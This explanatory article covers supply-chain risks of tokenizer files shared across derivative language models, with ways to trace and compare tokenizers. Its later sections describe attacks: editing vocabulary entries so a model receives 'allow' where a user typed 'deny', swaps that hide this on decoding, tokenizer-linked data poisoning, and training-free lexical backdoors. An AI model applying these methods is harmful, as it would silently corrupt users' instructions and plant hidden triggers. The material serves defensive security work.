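# Supply-chain risks of tokenizers shared across derivative language models

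## What a tokenizer does and why derivative models keep it

A tokenizer converts text into token IDs, the whole numbers that a language model processes, and converts the model's output IDs back into text. Each token ID stands for one piece of text, such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Developers build the tokenizer before they train the model and publish it as a small file alongside the model's weights, the learned numbers it uses to make predictions. Other people make derivative models from this base model by training it further on their own data, storing it with fewer bits, converting it to another file format or blending it with a related model. They usually keep the tokenizer unchanged.

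Developers have good technical reasons to keep the original tokenizer, but doing so creates a supply-chain risk, meaning that a fault in one component reaches everyone who builds on it. If someone alters a tokenizer file that many derivative models inherit, the altered file may change users' input before it reaches those models, or the models' output before users see it, even though the weights are unchanged.

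### One sentence, there and back

Hugging Face runs the main public site for sharing models and also makes a tokenizer library. *The tokenization pipeline*, the library's documentation, includes a worked example that applies a small tokenizer to the sentence "Hello, y'all! How are you 😁 ?" The tokenizer learned its pieces from Wikipedia articles.

Normalisation comes first and cleans up the characters. One normalizer in the documentation strips accents, turning "Héllò hôw are ü?" into "Hello how are u?". The sample sentence has no accents, so it passes through unchanged. A pre-tokenizer then splits the text at spaces and punctuation into eleven parts: Hello, the comma, y, the apostrophe, all, the exclamation mark, How, are, you, the emoji and the question mark. No token can span two of these parts.

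Within each part, the tokenizer then builds pieces, usually by byte-pair encoding. This method starts from single characters or bytes and joins neighbours in the order that the merge rules prescribe, until no rule applies. The rules join the letters of "Hello" into one piece. Rarer words stay in fragments. Another tokenizer in the same documentation, which uses a related method called WordPiece, splits "tokenizers" into "tok", "eni", "zer" and "s". Small changes in the text can move these boundaries. *Delta Tokenizer* (Zhang and Cao, 2026) describes a request that ends in "pipe". If the next characters are "line", the last token becomes "pipeline", and the ID for "pipe" disappears from the sequence.

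The tokenizer looks up the number of each piece, adds a start marker and an end marker, and hands over thirteen token IDs:

1, 27253, 16, 93, 11, 5097, 5, 7961, 5112, 6218, 0, 35, 2

Here 27253 means "Hello" and 5097 means "all". The 1 and the 2 are the markers. The 0 means "unknown", because this vocabulary has no entry for the emoji. The number 27253 is arbitrary, and a tokenizer built from other texts would have given "Hello" a different one.

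From this point on, the model works only with numbers. It first looks up each token ID in the embedding table, a matrix *E* with one row for each of the *V* token IDs and *d* columns, where *d* is the model's width. Token ID *i* selects row *E<sub>i</sub>*. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) describes the standard design, in which training adjusts the table's values together with the rest of the network. Row 27253 comes to represent "Hello" only because that number stood for "Hello" throughout training.

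The network's layers turn these rows into a final vector *h* of *d* numbers. A second matrix *W*, the output head, again has one row per token ID. The model scores each ID by multiplying its row with the vector, *z<sub>i</sub>* = *W<sub>i</sub>* · *h*, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>*)

The software picks an ID according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again for the next one.

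Decoding reverses the lookup. The tokenizer finds the text piece for each ID, drops the markers and joins what remains. For the thirteen IDs above, the library's default decoder returns "Hello , y ' all ! How are you ?", with stray spaces and no emoji. A decoder that suits the tokenizer's method fixes the spacing but cannot restore the emoji, because the ID 0 doesn't record which unknown character it replaced. Many current models avoid that loss by working on bytes, which can represent any character. However, one character's bytes may be split between two tokens, and the streaming decoder in Hugging Face's *Decoders*, which converts IDs to text while the model is still generating, has to handle these splits.

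### What the tokenizer file holds

Models in Hugging Face's format store all of these instructions in a file named `tokenizer.json`. In the repository of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba's Qwen team, that file takes up 11.4 MB of 16.4 GB, or about 0.07%. The repository also has a `vocab.json` and a `merges.txt`, which repeat the vocabulary and merge rules in an older layout.

GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers, stores the tokenizer in the same file as the weights. Its specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, requires one file to contain everything a program needs to load the model, so the tokenizer data are in the metadata, before the weights.

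| Part of `tokenizer.json` | What it does | Where GGUF keeps it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vocabulary | Pairs each text piece with its token ID | `tokenizer.ggml.tokens`, a list in which the position is the ID |
| Merge rules | Give the order in which pieces join | `tokenizer.ggml.merges` |
| Added tokens | Extra pieces from after the tokenizer's own training, often markers | `tokenizer.ggml.added_tokens`, with further fields for the IDs of the start, end, unknown and padding markers |
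| Normalizer and pre-tokenizer | Tidy and split the text | No field of their own in the specification |
| Post-processor | Adds the start and end markers | No field of its own, apart from the marker IDs |
| Decoder | Joins pieces back into text | No field of its own |

Where GGUF has no field for a tokenizer step, the program that runs the model implements that step in its own code. According to the specification, the result may be less accurate than the original tokenizer. The format also has an optional field, `tokenizer.huggingface.json`, for the entire original file, so a GGUF model can contain the same mapping twice.

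Tokenizers can be converted between the formats in both directions. The conversion script in llama.cpp, the best-known program for running GGUF models, reads the merge rules and added tokens from `tokenizer.json`. Hugging Face's Transformers library can load a tokenizer from a GGUF file and save it in its own format. Conversion preserves whatever mapping the original file contained.

### Why retraining leaves the mapping alone

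Training computes how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error, then adjusts the weights to reduce that error. It doesn't change the tokenizer, because software converts the text into token IDs before the network receives it, and the corrections passed back through the network go no further than the embedding table. `tokenizer.json` therefore stays byte-for-byte identical unless someone changes it.

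Anyone who changes the tokenizer has to account for the learned rows of *E* and *W*. Suppose the new tokenizer assigns 27253, the old ID for "Hello", to "river". The model still fetches the row it learned for "Hello", and it still raises the score of 27253 when a greeting is likely. If the new tokenizer only renumbers the old pieces, an engineer can reorder the rows of *E* and *W* to match, and the model behaves exactly as before. This repair doesn't work for a vocabulary with different pieces, because the model has no learned rows for the new ones. The inner layers have also adapted to how the old tokenizer split words.

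Small errors in the output rows can badly damage a model's predictions. Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*, rounded only the output head of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini to four bits per number. With plain rounding, perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, where lower is better) rose from 11.65 to 40.57. They point out that no learned layer comes after the head to correct its errors. Other models in their tests tolerated the same rounding well, so Phi-4-mini is a sensitive case. But a row that belongs to a different word is much further from the correct row than a rounded copy is.

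Qwen3.8-27B, which Qwen released in August 2026, gives an idea of the quantities. According to Qwen's model card it has 248,320 embedding rows, some of them padding, and a width of 5,120:

248,320 × 5,120 = 1,271,398,400

That is 1.27 billion numbers, or about 2.5 GB at two bytes each. If the output head is a separate matrix, both figures double. Training needs far more memory than storage does. *Kronecker Embeddings* puts it at roughly 16 bytes per trained parameter in a common setup, which makes about 20 GB for one of these matrices alone.

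Embedding and output matrices make up a larger share of small models. Qwen's published configuration for Qwen3-8B specifies two separate matrices of 151,936 × 4,096, which together hold 1.24 billion parameters, or 15% of the model. This agrees with Qwen's count for the base version, 8.2 billion parameters with embeddings and 6.95 billion without. In BLOOM-1.7B, an older multilingual model, Kadav and colleagues attribute about 30% of the nominal parameters to the output head. By Qwen's figures, the largest Qwen3.8 model has the same 248,320 rows at a width of 8,192, so a single matrix is less than 0.1% of its 2.4 trillion parameters. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Solar Open Technical Report*, call the overhead of the embedding table negligible above 100 billion parameters.

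The point about size is correct, but size is probably the smaller part of the work. New embedding rows have to be trained on text that contains their tokens, rare tokens seldom occur, and the rest of the network has to readjust at the same time. Developers can estimate starting values for the rows when they move a model to another family's vocabulary (a tokenizer transplant), but someone who only wants a better medical chatbot has no reason to attempt it.

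### Other reasons to keep it

Evaluating a new tokenizer also takes a lot of computing time. *Beyond Text Compression* (Lotz, Lopes and colleagues, 2025) compared six existing tokenizers by training a 2.7-billion-parameter model from scratch with each. Each model took between 1,650 and 2,120 hours on an H100 graphics processor, for a total of nearly 11,000. The choice of tokenizer made almost no difference on English tasks, but it mattered in translation, where a 350-million-parameter model with a multilingual tokenizer could beat a 2.7-billion-parameter model with an English-centred one. So a developer who works in English has little to gain from a new tokenizer, while one who adapts a model to Russian or Chinese may gain a lot.

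Some developers borrow a tokenizer even for a model they train from scratch. They rarely document their reasons, but Lotz and colleagues think cost is the likely explanation. They group Llama 2, Mistral and Phi-3-mini, which come from three different companies, as using the same tokenizer.

Researchers also keep the same tokenizer to make models easier to compare. *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table* (2026) replaces the learned embedding table with fixed codes and uses the same 65,536-token tokenizer for every variant, so that the tokenizer cannot account for any difference in the results. Perplexity is usually an average over tokens, so the perplexities of two models that split the same page into different numbers of tokens are on different scales.

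A new vocabulary also makes stored data unusable. Training teams often convert a large body of text to token IDs once and keep the IDs. Live services save a model's intermediate results for text it has already processed in a KV cache and look them up by token ID, so results saved under one mapping can't be reused under another. Zhang and Cao recorded 153,951 calls from the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, and caching covered 88 to 94% of the input tokens, depending on the agent.

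Serving software has to reproduce exactly the token IDs the model saw in training, which is difficult. Zhang and Cao checked a fast encoder named Gigatoken against the Hugging Face library and found 558 disagreements in 41.8 billion encodings. Nearly all came from rare characters that newer Unicode tables classify differently. Another program, fastokens, reuses earlier tokens without checking the boundary where they meet new text, and it returned wrong IDs for 78 of 279 requests. An operator whose software handles one tokenizer correctly has good reason to keep that tokenizer.

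Two common techniques also rely on models sharing a vocabulary. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. The check compares the two models' probabilities for the same token ID, so the IDs must mean the same thing in both models unless extra software translates between them. Merging combines the corresponding weights of two models, for example by taking a weighted average. If row 27253 of the embedding matrix represents "Hello" in one model and "river" in the other, the averaged row represents neither word.

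### Which derivative models involve training

People speak of derivative models as if all of them had gone through some further training. Many have not.

A full fine-tune continues training on new examples and can change every weight, including the embedding rows. An adapter involves much less training. The usual method, LoRA, freezes each chosen weight matrix *M* of the base model and learns two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product it adds to *M*. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank (the thin dimension) of 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The embedding table is usually not one of the chosen matrices. An adapter cannot run without its base model, so it also depends on token IDs keeping the meanings they had in that model.

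Quantization usually involves no training. Kadav and colleagues calibrated each model by running 128 Wikipedia articles through it to help choose the rounding. In their packed version of Phi-4-mini, they preserved the 194 tensors (blocks of weights) outside the output head byte for byte. The exception is quantization-aware training, which adapts the weights to the rounding.

Format conversion only changes how the weights are laid out. The verification record in NVIDIA's *Qwen3.8-27B* describes an export of that model from NVIDIA's training format back to Hugging Face's. The export took four processors one minute and 55 seconds, and the result had the same 1,199 named tensors and the same number of weight bytes as the source. A merge is arithmetic on existing weights, and the person who makes it normally copies one parent's tokenizer.

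Quantized copies, conversions and merges usually pass on a tokenizer without any training that could adapt the weights to it. Fine-tunes and adapters do involve training, but they also start from the inherited tokenizer file.

### The file that is easiest to change

NVIDIA's AI Red Team attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. Its 2024 *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* notes that developers often retrain or fine-tune a model without changing its tokenizer, and that hundreds of derivative models may use the same one. Unlike the weights, which are binary data that nobody can read by eye, the tokenizer is plain text that anyone with write access to the repository or to a local copy can edit with minimal tools. Such an edit could make the model receive "allow" where the user wrote "deny".

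Somebody who can rewrite the weight files could swap two embedding rows, which would have much the same effect on the input as editing the tokenizer. But that requires changing a file of several gigabytes, and any check on the weights would detect the change. Editing the tokenizer leaves every weight file in Hugging Face's format untouched, so a check that covers only those files will pass. However, vocabulary files are plain text, so a defender can compare two of them line by line, which is far easier than explaining the differences between two sets of retrained weights.

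## Finding out which tokenizer a model inherited and who else uses it

Anyone who deploys a derivative model can trace its tokenizer in four steps: look up the declared base model, compare the digests of the two models' tokenizer files, compare the files' parsed contents if the digests differ, and compare the token IDs that the two tokenizers produce for a test text. None of these steps requires running the model, so an ordinary laptop is enough.

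### Reading the declared base model

On Hugging Face, the metadata of a fine-tuned model can include a tag that starts with `base_model:finetune:` and names the parent repository. For *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the metadata of 1.86 million models and used tags like this to draw family trees of fine-tunes, quantized copies, adapters and merges. Some lineages run to nearly 40 generations. Since the declared parent may also be a derivative model, the search has to continue until it reaches a model with no parent.

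The tag is only the publisher's own statement, and some publishers leave it out. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression*, surveyed public language models on Hugging Face and found fine-tuned models without metadata identifying their base. Derivative models also tend to have less documentation. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's model card was on average about twice as long as its child's, and that about 30% of derivative models had cards with wording such as "automatically generated".

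Where the tag is missing, the weights can help. Wang and colleagues line up the weights of two models that have the same architecture and count the bits that differ:

*D* = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>i</sub> *H*(*w<sub>i</sub>*, *w′<sub>i</sub>*)

Here *n* is the number of weights and *H* counts the differing bits in each pair. A fine-tune's weights stay close to those of its base model. When the researchers subtracted the weights of Llama-3.1-8B from those of three of its fine-tunes, the differences were small and centred on zero. The differences between Llama-3.1-8B and three models from the Mistral-7B family, which has almost the same architecture, were much larger.

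Either method identifies the likely base model, and the derivative probably uses that model's tokenizer. Related models generally share a tokenizer, so the sample in *TokenPrint*, a 2026 paper about recognising related models, has no related pair with different ones. But models that share a tokenizer aren't necessarily related. According to *TokenPrint*, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and the models that DeepSeek built on Qwen all have the same core vocabulary although they belong to different lineages. The paper's fingerprint told these lineages apart with a score of 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

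### Comparing file digests

The next step is to compute the SHA-256 digest of `tokenizer.json` in both repositories. Equal digests mean the files are byte-for-byte identical. Delta Tokenizer, Zhang and Cao's program for faster tokenization of long conversations, computes the file's digest every time it loads a model and looks it up in a table of eleven tokenizers they have tested. An earlier result can't be relied on, because a publisher can replace the file at any time.

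However, the digest covers only one file, and the software that loads a tokenizer may combine several. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, `tokenizer.json` lists 26 special strings, such as chat markers, which the tokenizer keeps whole. A separate configuration file adds seven more, so the loaded tokenizer has 33. Two models could therefore have the same `tokenizer.json` and still split some text differently. A matching digest also doesn't show that the parent's file is sound. If somebody altered that file before the child's publisher copied it, the digests would still match, and only comparing it with a trusted copy would expose the change.

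Different digests are weak evidence that two tokenizers differ. Zhang and Cao found 48 public repositories whose files differ in bytes from one of their eleven but describe the same tokenizer. In 46 of these, the difference was JSON formatting or an older way of writing the same fields. For the other two, the loading software built an identical tokenizer from each repository's files.

A GGUF model normally has no separate `tokenizer.json` to hash, so its user has to go straight to the contents.

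### Comparing the contents

A short script can compare two tokenizers part by part, including their vocabulary, merge rules, added tokens and normalizer, and show where they differ. In one harmless example, Zhang and Cao report that DeepSeek-V4-Flash keeps all 818 of DeepSeek-V3's special strings under the same IDs and adds 465 new ones, while the rest of the tokenizer file is the same.

The script has to treat missing fields as the loading library does. GPT-2's file omits the `use_regex` field, so Hugging Face's library assumes "true" and applies GPT-2's rule for splitting text. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) point out in *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* that a script that treated the missing field as "false" would misclassify GPT-2 itself.

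For tokenizers that differ in many places, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, propose three measures:

- Coverage: 100 × |*V<sub>i</sub>* ∩ *V<sub>j</sub>*| / |*V<sub>i</sub>*|, the percentage of vocabulary *i* that also occurs in vocabulary *j*.
- ID agreement: the percentage of shared pieces that have the same token ID in both.
- Identical splits: the percentage of test strings that both tokenizers cut in the same places.

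Coverage, the share of one vocabulary's entries that also appear in another, depends on the direction of comparison. Regmi and colleagues count 128,815 entries in DeepSeek-V3's vocabulary, all of which also appear in DeepSeek-V4-Flash's, so coverage in that direction is 100%. In the other direction, it is 99.6% (128,815 of 129,280 entries). Full coverage in only one direction suggests that one vocabulary extends the other.

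High overlap alone doesn't prove inheritance, since tokenizers built separately from similar web pages will share many words. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compares ten vocabularies and finds that Google's multilingual BERT and Meta's M2M-100 form a group of their own. The paper attributes this mostly to overlap in their languages and training text. Matching IDs are stronger evidence, because two independent tokenizers may both contain "Hello" but would give it the same ID only by chance. The first few hundred IDs are probably an exception, since they often stand for single bytes in a standard order.

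### Comparing token IDs on a test text

The last step is to run a test text through both tokenizers, using the software that will serve the model, and compare the token IDs. This checks the file, any extra configuration, the library's defaults and the serving code together. Comparing only where the text splits isn't enough, because swapping the IDs of two vocabulary entries leaves the splits unchanged.

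Agreement only covers the text in the test. Suppose that two tokenizers disagree on a single token, which makes up a fraction *f* of ordinary text. If its occurrences are independent, a test of *n* tokens misses it with probability

(1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≈ e<sup>−*fn*</sup>

If two tokenizers differ only in how they handle a token that occurs once in a million, a test of 100,000 tokens will miss the difference about 90% of the time. Text that includes chat markers, accented letters, digits, unusual spacing and several scripts is therefore a better test than ordinary prose.

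Even a test on difficult strings can miss a fault. Zhang and Cao deliberately removed a check on character normalisation from their program and ran it on awkward strings. With Qwen3's tokenizer, 2,115 of 100,000 strings came out wrong. None did with two other tokenizers that normalise text in the same way, because their splitting rules happened to hide the fault. Comparing every vocabulary entry is more thorough and belongs with the checks against a trusted copy.

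### Eleven files in 157 repositories

In August 2026, Zhang and Cao downloaded tokenizer files from public repositories and looked for exact copies of their eleven. They found 146.

| File taken from | SHA-256 digest begins | Other repositories with the same file | Which ones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | `aeb13307a71a` | 79 | Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 480 billion parameters, three NVIDIA models |
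| Qwen3.5-0.8B | `5f9e4d4901a9` | 19 | Larger Qwen3.5 models, Qwen3.6 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | `623c34567aeb` | 16 | Other NVIDIA Nemotron-3 models |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | `8f9f37ca37fd` | 7 | Other DeepSeek-V4 models |
| GLM-5.2 | `19e773648cb4` | 7 | GLM-4.7-Flash to GLM-5.3-Flash |
| OLMo-3-7B | `73fd5254624f` | 7 | Other OLMo-3 and OLMo-3.1 models |
| Llama-3.1-8B | `76e48799b099` | 3 | Larger Llama 3.1 models |
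| gpt-oss-120b | `0614fe83cada` | 3 | Other gpt-oss models |
| DeepSeek-V3 | `621ac2e32d0d` | 2 | Other DeepSeek-V3 models |
| Ministral-3-8B | `d5f6046775b1` | 2 | Other Ministral-3 sizes |
| MiniMax-M3 | `bb1f1626cf01` | 1 | A quantized copy |

With the eleven originals and the 48 repositories that describe the same tokenizers in different bytes, this makes 205 repositories for eleven tokenizers.

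The list leaves out many derivative models, so its counts are best read as minimums. Most entries are other sizes, later versions or quantized releases from the original publisher. For example, the Llama 3.1 row has three repositories, all Meta's own, and omits the many fine-tunes other people have made.

Each repository also holds its own copy of the file. If an intruder changed the file in Qwen's repository today, the three NVIDIA models would keep the old version until someone at NVIDIA fetched a new one. Only people who copied the file after the change would be exposed.

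### Companies that share a vocabulary

The developer's name on a model is a poor guide to its tokenizer. In *Compressed Code*, Siniaev, Chelombitko and Komissarov (2026) found only three vocabularies among leading open models for programming from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and the smaller company Nexusflow. Seven models have the Qwen2.5 vocabulary: two of Alibaba's own, Nexusflow's Athene-V2-Chat and four small versions of DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek made those four by training Qwen models to imitate R1. It made two more from Llama models, and these have Llama 3.1's vocabulary. The full-size DeepSeek-R1 shares a third vocabulary with DeepSeek-V3, so a user who knows only that a model is "DeepSeek-R1" can't tell which of the three tokenizers it has.

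NVIDIA uses more than one outside vocabulary. The tokenizer file in its Nemotron-Terminal-32B is byte-for-byte identical to Qwen3-8B's. Nemotron-3-Nano-4B has the same merge rules, splitting pattern and vocabulary as Ministral-3-8B, from the French company Mistral, except for 14 special strings. Those strings make the digests differ, so someone who compared only the digests would think the two tokenizers were unrelated.

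GPT-4's vocabulary has spread further, although OpenAI never released the model's weights. Nayeem and Rafiei compared GPT-4's tokenizer with that of StableLM-2, a model from a British developer. The two share 100,256 base tokens, all with the same IDs, and they split all 3,626 test words identically. StableLM-2 has therefore inherited GPT-4's tendency to use more tokens for British words. In both tokenizers, British words such as "lift" need on average 16.3% more tokens than American counterparts such as "elevator".

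Meta's Llama 3 and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 also started from this OpenAI vocabulary, according to *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*. So the small DeepSeek-R1 models that DeepSeek built on Llama contain part of that vocabulary but none of OpenAI's weights. Base-model tags would not reveal this connection because they record where the weights came from.

### An old splitting rule in most text-generation models

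A flaw can persist in the same way as a vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, splits text with a rule that treats a word as an unbroken run of letters. Many South and Southeast Asian scripts write vowels as marks attached to consonants. Unicode does not classify those marks as letters, so the rule cuts words at the marks. The Nepali word for "Nepali" has six characters, three of them marks, and the rule splits it into six parts.

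Byte-pair encoding can't rejoin these parts, so Regmi and colleagues conclude that the number of tokens in any text *s*, |*T*(*s*)|, is at least the number of parts the rule produces, |*P*(*s*)|. For Nepali, this lower bound is 4.67 tokens per word, but it drops to 1.14 with a rule that allows marks inside words.

They then trained pairs of tokenizers that differed only in this rule. With equal amounts of Nepali and English training text, the old rule gave 4.78 tokens per Nepali word and the corrected one gave 1.58. Raising the Nepali share of the training text from 5% to 95% changed the old rule's figure by 1.7% and the corrected rule's by 33.9%, so more data could not repair the old tokenizer. A small language model with the corrected tokenizer also predicted Nepali text 4.43% better for the same amount of computing. OpenAI has already fixed the rule in GPT-4o's tokenizer.

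Regmi and colleagues also checked how common the old rule still was. They took the 2,000 most downloaded repositories on Hugging Face and the 2,000 most downloaded text-generation repositories, which came to 3,479 after removing duplicates. They could classify 1,345 of the text-generation repositories, which had 412 distinct `tokenizer.json` files. The old rule appeared in 63.3% of these repositories and 52.9% of the distinct files, and the affected repositories accounted for 72.5% of the downloads over 30 days.

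The three percentages differ because they measure shares of repositories, files and downloads respectively. A base model with fifty fine-tunes can add fifty to the count of repositories but only one to the count of files. Downloads depend on what a few large users fetch that month. The first two percentages imply about 851 affected repositories and 218 affected files, or 3.9 repositories per affected file, compared with 2.5 per unaffected file. So people have copied the affected files somewhat more than the others.

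Dividing 1,345 repositories by 412 files gives an average of 3.3 repositories per file. That slightly overstates the sharing, because some of the repositories have no `tokenizer.json`. It also misses some sharing, because files that describe the same tokenizer in different bytes, like the 48 that Zhang and Cao found, are counted separately.

The census shows that a tokenizer flaw can last for seven years in widely used models, even after a public fix. This is partly because developers copy files, and partly because Hugging Face's library applies the GPT-2 rule by default, so developers who train a new tokenizer can pick up the rule without copying a file. The default helps explain why as many as 218 different files have the rule. A malicious edit to one vocabulary file, by contrast, would spread only through copies.

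The figures also measure exposure, not harm, since the rule makes no difference to a model that handles only English. Yet among the 78 text-generation repositories tagged with an affected language, 67.9% still had the old rule. Derived models inherit fixes in the same way. Qwen3.5-9B has the corrected rule, but Qwen3-0.6B has the old one, and a model derived from Qwen3 keeps the old rule unless its publisher replaces the tokenizer.

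### Does one tokenizer serve hundreds of models?

NVIDIA's AI Red Team has suggested that hundreds of derivative models may use one tokenizer, which is about right for an average base model. In early 2025, Wang and colleagues counted 447,457 fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face, 99.64% of the language models in their count. That leaves roughly 1,600 base models, with an average of about 280 fine-tunes each.

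Model family trees differ widely in size, so an average can mislead. Laufer and colleagues traced 146 derivatives of IBM's granite-3.1. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, five as fine-tunes and 13 as quantized copies, and only two of the fine-tunes had descendants of their own. Other trees in the study are considerably larger.

Family trees overstate how many models share a tokenizer where a fine-tune has changed its vocabulary, and understate it where a publisher releases several sizes, because each size counts as a separate base model. Laufer and colleagues, for example, treat Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B as two families. The Qwen3-8B file occurs in models of many sizes, each of which can have its own tree, so "hundreds" is probably too low for a popular series. The tree counts also date from 2025, when the number of public models on Hugging Face had tripled to 1.5 million in about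 a year, so today's families are likely to be larger.

Most derivative models have very few users, though. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed downloads of 1.88 million models from June 2020 to August 2025. The 851,000 models with at least 200 downloads made up 97.6% of the total, while more than a million others shared the remaining 2.4%. The 2,875 models that had reached the weekly top 200 at some point accounted for almost half of all downloads. An average of 280 fine-tunes per base model is consistent with Regmi and colleagues' 3.3 repositories per file because they looked only at the most downloaded repositories, which don't include most fine-tunes.

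Download counts are a better guide than repository counts to how many people a bad tokenizer file could reach. Many downloads go through intermediaries. Among models less than a year old in August 2025, the account lmstudio-community, which repackages other developers' models for personal computers, had 16.4% of downloads, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek's own account and 4.6% for Qwen's. A person who uses a repackaged model should compare its tokenizer with the original developer's, because the repackager may have changed it.

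### When sharing matters without any altered file

A model that reuses a vocabulary unchanged can also inherit its weaknesses. GPT-2's vocabulary has an entry for "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username. The name was common in the text OpenAI used to build the tokenizer but nearly absent from the text it used to train the model, so the token's embedding hardly changed from its random starting value. The model behaves erratically when the token appears. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) calls such entries under-trained tokens and describes ways to find them. Models that adopted GPT-2's vocabulary, such as EleutherAI's GPT-J, inherited the entry.

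A shared tokenizer can also help an attacker who doesn't modify the tokenizer file. *SteganoBackdoor* (Xue, Zhang and Xie, 2025) studied poisoned training examples, which teach a model a hidden reaction to a chosen phrase. In one experiment, the researchers added 50 poisoned examples to more than 67,000 sentences from film reviews so that a model trained on the mixture would label a negative review "positive" whenever it contained the phrase. They prepared the examples with one model and trained several others on them. The table gives the share of test reviews for which the attack worked.

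| Model used to prepare the poison | Success on Qwen1.5-1.8B | Success on Qwen1.5-7B | Success on Llama-3.2-3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 96.3% | 97.2% | 7.9% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 98.1% | over 99% | 4.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.9% | 11.2% | over 99% |

The two Qwen models share a tokenizer, and the Llama model has a different one. BERT and RoBERTa, two older models that also have different tokenizers, gave a similar result, with rates of 92 to 94% when the poison matched the tokenizer and about 6% when it did not. The 6% may be little more than the models' ordinary mistakes.

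Xue and colleagues conclude that the poison is tied to the tokenizer and not to particular weights, but their experiment doesn't fully separate the two explanations. The Qwen models also share a developer, an architecture and probably much of their training data, while the Llama model differs in all of these. Models from different companies with nearly the same vocabulary, such as Nemotron-3 and Ministral-3, would make a cleaner test.

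If the conclusion holds, an attacker can prepare poisoned data on any public model that has the target's tokenizer, without access to the target's weights. A base-model tag is enough to choose such a model. Defenders who screen suspicious training data on a stand-in model also need one with the same tokenizer as the model they want to protect, or the poison may have no visible effect on the stand-in.

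## Judging what an altered vocabulary does to text going in

Someone who edits a vocabulary file can make the model receive a different sentence from the one the user typed. NVIDIA's AI Red Team calls this an encoding attack. The user's screen and the application's text logs still show the original sentence, because the change takes effect later, when the tokenizer looks up the token IDs.

### One changed entry

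The team's example uses bert-base-uncased, a small English model that Google released in 2018. Its tokenizer converts "deny all unauthorized users" into six IDs:

101, 9772, 2035, 24641, 5198, 102

The first and last are the start and end markers, and each word between them has a single ID. "Deny" is 9772. The word "allow", which isn't in the sentence, is 3499. If someone changes the entry for "deny" to 3499, the same sentence becomes:

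101, 3499, 2035, 24641, 5198, 102

An unaltered tokenizer produces exactly this sequence for "allow all unauthorized users". The model receives only the sequence, so it cannot distinguish the two requests.

This can be written as an equation. Let *T* be the original tokenizer, *T′* the altered one and *M* the model, and let σ(*s*) be the sentence *s* with the changed word replaced:

*M*(*T′*(*s*)) = *M*(*T*(σ(*s*)))

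A deployer can therefore predict the effect of a vocabulary edit without making it, by typing the sentence the edit would produce into the unaltered model. For the same reason, experiments in which researchers replace words in a prompt are evidence about altered tokenizers.

The equation holds only for words that have a token of their own. An edit to a fragment such as "tok" would affect every word that contains it. Most words also have several written forms. This model's tokenizer converts all text to lower case first, but many newer vocabularies have separate entries for "deny", "Deny" and the same words with a space in front. Editing one of these entries would leave the others unchanged, along with "denied" and "refuse".

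### Collisions and swaps

NVIDIA's edit creates a collision by giving "deny" the same ID as "allow", 3499, which leaves no string with the ID 9772. A swap would also give "allow" the ID 9772, so every ID would still belong to exactly one string. A tokenizer should pair strings and IDs one to one, but AutoTokenizer, the usual loader in Hugging Face's Transformers library, doesn't enforce this.

| Vocabulary | ID of "deny" | ID of "allow" | What the model receives for "deny all unauthorized users" | What the same tokenizer gives when it decodes those IDs |
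| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 9772 | 3499 | deny all unauthorized users | deny all unauthorized users |
| Collision | 3499 | 3499 | allow all unauthorized users | Either sentence, depending on the software |
| Swap | 3499 | 9772 | allow all unauthorized users | deny all unauthorized users |

A collision is easier to find in the file than a swap, because one ID appears twice and another is missing. It can also show up in use, because the tokenizer has no text to print if a chat model's answer contains the missing ID, 9772. A swap leaves each ID assigned to exactly one token, so it passes the obvious test of converting a sentence to IDs and back.

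However, a swap affects both words. A request to allow a new colleague into a system reaches the model as a request to deny that colleague access, and the colleague will probably complain. A collision does not change requests that contain "allow".

A chat model normally decodes its reply with the same tokenizer file that encoded the prompt, which can hide a swap of two words from the user. Suppose "deny" and "allow" are swapped, and a user types "deny all unauthorized users". The model receives "allow all unauthorized users" and answers that it will allow them, but the screen shows that it will deny them, which looks like confirmation of the original instruction. If the model also changes a setting from "false" to "true", decoding doesn't reverse that change because it contains neither swapped word, so the setting follows the wrong instruction.

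### The first academic study

The idea predates NVIDIA's post. In *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models*, Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) say they were the first to study open models' tokenizers as a security risk. They tried two ways to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger word sets off, without training the model.

Substitution swaps the trigger's ID with another word's. In the paper's example, a sentence calls Joe Biden one of the most unpopular presidents in U.S. history. After the edit, the model receives "popular" instead of "unpopular" and labels the sentence positive. When there are several triggers, a program pairs them with words of roughly opposite meaning, because a randomly chosen word might mean much the same as the trigger and change nothing.

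Insertion keeps the trigger but adds a word next to it. The altered tokenizer cuts the trigger into smaller fragments, one of which has the ID of an unrelated word, so the model might receive "good obama" where the text has "Obama". Insertion can't work on a trigger that the tokenizer already splits into single characters, such as "U.S."

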